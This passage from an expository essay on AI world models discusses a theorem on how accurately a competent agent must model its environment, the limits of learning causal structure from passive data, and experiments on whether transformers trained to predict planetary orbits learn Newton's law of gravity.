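√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the limit on the error in the recovered model is 0.1 for goals with 101 steps and 0.01 for goals with 10,001 steps. So even an unreliable agent must have accurate information about its environment if it can manage very long tasks. In simulations, the error fell as goals got longer, at about the predicted rate.

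The proof again uses switching points. For example, we could ask a robot to choose between the goal of a sticky door opening at most k times in 100 pushes and the goal of it opening more than k times. If the robot's preference changes when k reaches about 70, the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step, even an optimal one, put no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to choose the best available action, and it would make the same choice between two actions if they worked 90 and 80 per cent of the time as it would if they worked 20 and 10 per cent of the time.

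The theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000 and goals with 101 steps, even an optimal agent's estimate may be off by 0.0014, which is 14 times the true probability. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, which are a serious problem for AIXI.

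Like AIXI's environments, a world model in this sense need only predict the effects of the agent's own actions, so an agent can have one without having recovered a causal model. The term "world model" has no fixed meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

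### Where the competence would come from

These theorems assume that the agent is already competent and don't explain how it could become competent. For example, suppose we give an agent the engineer's log of the valve and the alarm, then ask it to bet on the alarm. With probability 1/4, someone forces the alarm off. Otherwise someone opens the valve by hand.

If the valve causes the alarm, the alarm is on with probability 3/4 × 7/8, or 0.66, and the agent should bet that it is on. If the alarm causes the valve to open, or if pressure causes both, the probability is 3/4 × 9/16, or 0.42, and the agent should bet that the alarm is off. The log is equally probable in all three cases, so an agent with no other evidence must follow the same betting strategy in each. If it always bets that the alarm is on, its regret is 0.16 in the two cases where that is the wrong bet. If it always bets that the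 alarm is off, its regret is 0.31 in the case where that is wrong. Even if it randomises its bets, it can't guarantee a regret below about 0.10.

This agent may predict new entries in the log as well as anyone could, as Solomonoff's theorem implies. If its prior favoured the right causal model by luck, it would be competent here too.

Richens and Everitt reach a similar conclusion for any form of training. If the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't become robust. They describe adapting to new conditions as a task that contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, their result is a reason to doubt that passive prediction produces robust agents, unless the agents also have suitable assumptions or some experience of interventions.

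Training in many different environments could give an agent the experience it needs to learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt suggest that an agent rewarded across many environments has an incentive to learn one, because it can't generalise well without it. They add that this incentive doesn't guarantee the agent will learn one.

The agent must also cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones such as the pressure. Probably no person or machine can do this outside a very small environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. It therefore makes more sense to ask which interventions a real agent handles well than whether it has the full causal model.

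### A network that predicts orbits

The history of astronomy suggests that good prediction may eventually lead to an understanding of causes. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

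A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, learned to predict the next position of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens of data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match with the true values and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

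Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network generalised from small amounts of new data. They made 100 small datasets from simple functions of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies with an "oracle", a program that received these quantities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in very similar states.

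A more direct test was whether the network could predict gravitational force. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it still predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

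One possible objection is that the network couldn't have learned the planets' masses from their orbits, while the oracle received them directly. A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its orbit, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around the sun. Vafa and colleagues ran checks that answer most of this objection. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces to remove the effect of mass. In the search for a formula, they gave the network two true values from each test system so that it could infer the constant part of the force. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal much more about the masses. The formula for that network had the force falling exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

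A more serious difficulty is that the data didn't favor Newton's account over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A program that fitted ellipses could therefore predict the data as well as one that calculated forces. The experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without having learned the force law, but not what it would learn from planets that disturb one another's orbits, where ellipses alone would not be enough.

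Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on records of games until the networks almost always predicted legal moves, then trained one of them to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The network had often kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

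They also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates were poor. The test was small and the developers have since replaced these models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Later tests with fewer positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols with a *linear probe*, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches a chosen quantity, and got an R² of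 only about 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't work out distances, and so can't work out gravity. But the network's nearly perfect predictions suggest that it had usable information about position in some form that the probe missed.

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and a simpler set of single-planet orbits. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, and networks trained this way predicted better than those that used bins. The law of force still didn't appear until they limited how many past positions the network could see.

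| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network was given a planet's last 100 positions, it seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. When it was given only the last two, it seemed to calculate the force, as in Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues chose two because Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its last two when the time step is short. They describe this restriction as a simple and general assumption, and it is much weaker than building in the law of gravity, but they chose it because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

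The high R² for force is also less surprising than it seems. Without force, a planet would continue in a straight line at the same speed, so its next position would follow from the last two. The difference between that position and the true one is roughly proportional to the force. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore calculate something close to the force, whether or not it would use that value in another task. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the generalisation tests that the earlier network had failed.

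The network that saw 100 positions predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data.
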